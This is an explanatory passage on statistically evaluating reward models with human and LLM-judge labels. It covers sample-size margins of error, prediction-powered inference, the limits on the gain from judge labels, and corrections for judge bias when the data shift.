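Correcting a suspected bias without labels can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a correction for a judge's preference for long answers. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, the longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the judge's success at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. Labels are needed to determine whether length is a spurious feature in the new data.

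### Labelling a sample of the new data

A random sample of labelled pairs gives an estimate that doesn't depend on any trend. If the evaluator is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. At 75% accuracy, the margin is about ±4.2 points with 400 labels and about ±1.9 points with 2,000. Answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, so 2,000 pairs from 200 prompts would usually give a wider margin than 2,000 independent pairs.

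With 400 labels, a developer can tell a reward model that is 75% accurate on new data from one that is 60% accurate. Detecting an effective robustness of 2 points takes far more labels. Even if the trend were known exactly, a developer with 2,000 labels would detect it only about half the time, and would need about 3,700 to detect it 80% of the time.

The trend is never known exactly, so its uncertainty has to be added. Suppose a reward model scores 80% on 2,000 held-out pairs and 75% on 2,000 new ones, where the fitted line predicts 73%. Suppose also that the line's own standard error is 1 point at this position, and that one more point of ID accuracy adds one point to the prediction. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

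| Source of error | Standard error | Margin including the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs | 0.97 points | ±1.9 points |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.89 points | ±2.6 points |
| Fitted line | 1.00 point | ±3.2 points |

The measured 2 points are well within this margin. Labelling 20,000 new pairs instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin only to ±2.7 points, because the other two errors would remain.

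A standard error of 1 point for the line is realistic, and perhaps optimistic. When Baek and colleagues repeatedly fitted lines to ten networks at a time on ImageNet-V2, the difference between the accuracy and agreement slopes had a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.06. For a model half a unit from the centre of the fitted models on the probit scale, a slope error of 0.07 changes a prediction near 75% by about 1 point. The line would probably be less certain for reward models, whose accuracies have been more scattered. Ordinary models also lie a little off any line, so a small positive value isn't enough to show that an intervention worked.

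Testing all the models on the same new pairs makes it easier to compare them, because an unusually hard sample lowers every model's score. Suppose two models judge the same 2,000 pairs, and only the first is right on 7% of them and only the second on 5%. The first model's accuracy is then 2 points higher, with a margin of error of ±1.5 points. If each model had its own sample of 2,000 pairs, the margin would be about ±2.7 points. A developer choosing between two reward models therefore needs far fewer labels than one who wants to measure effective robustness.

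### Combining human labels with judge labels

An AI judge can label thousands of new pairs cheaply, and a smaller human sample can correct its bias. The usual method is prediction-powered inference. Let $y$ be 1 if the reward model chose the answer that a person preferred, and let $\hat y$ be 1 if it chose the answer that the judge preferred. With $n$ pairs labelled by both and $N$ labelled only by the judge, the estimated accuracy is

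$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

For example, a reward model matches the judge's labels on 80% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, it matches the judge's labels on 79% and human labels on 72%. The judge's labels overstate accuracy by 7 points on those 400 pairs, so the estimated accuracy on the 10,000 pairs is $80 - 7 = 73\%$.

A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. To avoid this, a refinement multiplies every $\hat y$ by a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased judge, and that with a well-chosen weight its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

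How much the judge can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between $y$ and $\hat y$. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that $n$ randomly sampled human labels can become worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many judge labels one adds. No other unbiased method that treats the scores as a black box can do better.

Suppose the reward model is right on 75% of pairs and the judge on 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, adding the judge's labels to 400 human labels gives at most the precision of about 570 human labels. If they are both wrong on 10% of pairs, instead of the 5% expected by chance, that figure falls to about 510, and the margin of error shrinks only from ±4.2 points with human labels alone to about ±3.8.

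When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. Even a judge that usually agrees with people may add less than that, or nothing. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. A judge that rejects those 10 and also 10 good answers agrees with people on 90 answers, and can make each human label as informative as up to 1.8 labels. A judge that accepts every answer also agrees with people on 90, but it adds no information.

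In Dorner's tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the gain from GPT-4 was always less than a factor of two. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the gain can be at most a factor of four.

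The limit of two may often apply to preference data. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human votes in only 68% of LMArena-style comparisons. The reward models that Lin and colleagues trained on Arena data had held-out accuracies of about 75% to 81%, although they were tested on different pairs.

Ranking reward models by how often they agree with such a judge, without human labels, can put a worse model above a better one. Suppose the judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs. One reward model is right on the same 70 and 10 more, and a better one is right on the same 70 and 20 more. The first agrees with the judge on 90 pairs and the second on only 80, because the second is right on more of the pairs the judge gets wrong.

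### A test on human votes, and the effect of old labels

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested several ways to correct for judge errors using Chatbot Arena votes. They estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models, with GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, of which a random 10% served as human labels. In some comparisons, the 90% intervals from uncorrected judge labels never contained the true win rate over 1,000 random splits. The intervals from weighted prediction-powered inference contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide.

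The correction removed the bias, but there is little evidence that using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give 90% intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. With so few labels, estimating the correction may add more uncertainty than the judge removes.

The error-rate correction that Lee and colleagues recommend gave much wider intervals, from 76 to 96 points, but it has an advantage when the human labels come from older data. For example, the judge from the first section accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If 70% of the answers in the old labelled set are correct but only 50% of the new ones are, the judge accepts 72% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old bias of 2 points and gives 58%, which is 8 points too high. The error-rate correction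 gives exactly 50%.

That correction fails if the judge's error rates also change, as they did in Fiedler's biology results. Drawing the human-labelled examples at random from the new data avoids both problems.

Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the choice of examples to label doesn't depend on earlier results, so they don't allow labeling mainly the examples where the models disagree or the results still look close. Several recent extensions do allow this, including one for ranking language models in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).
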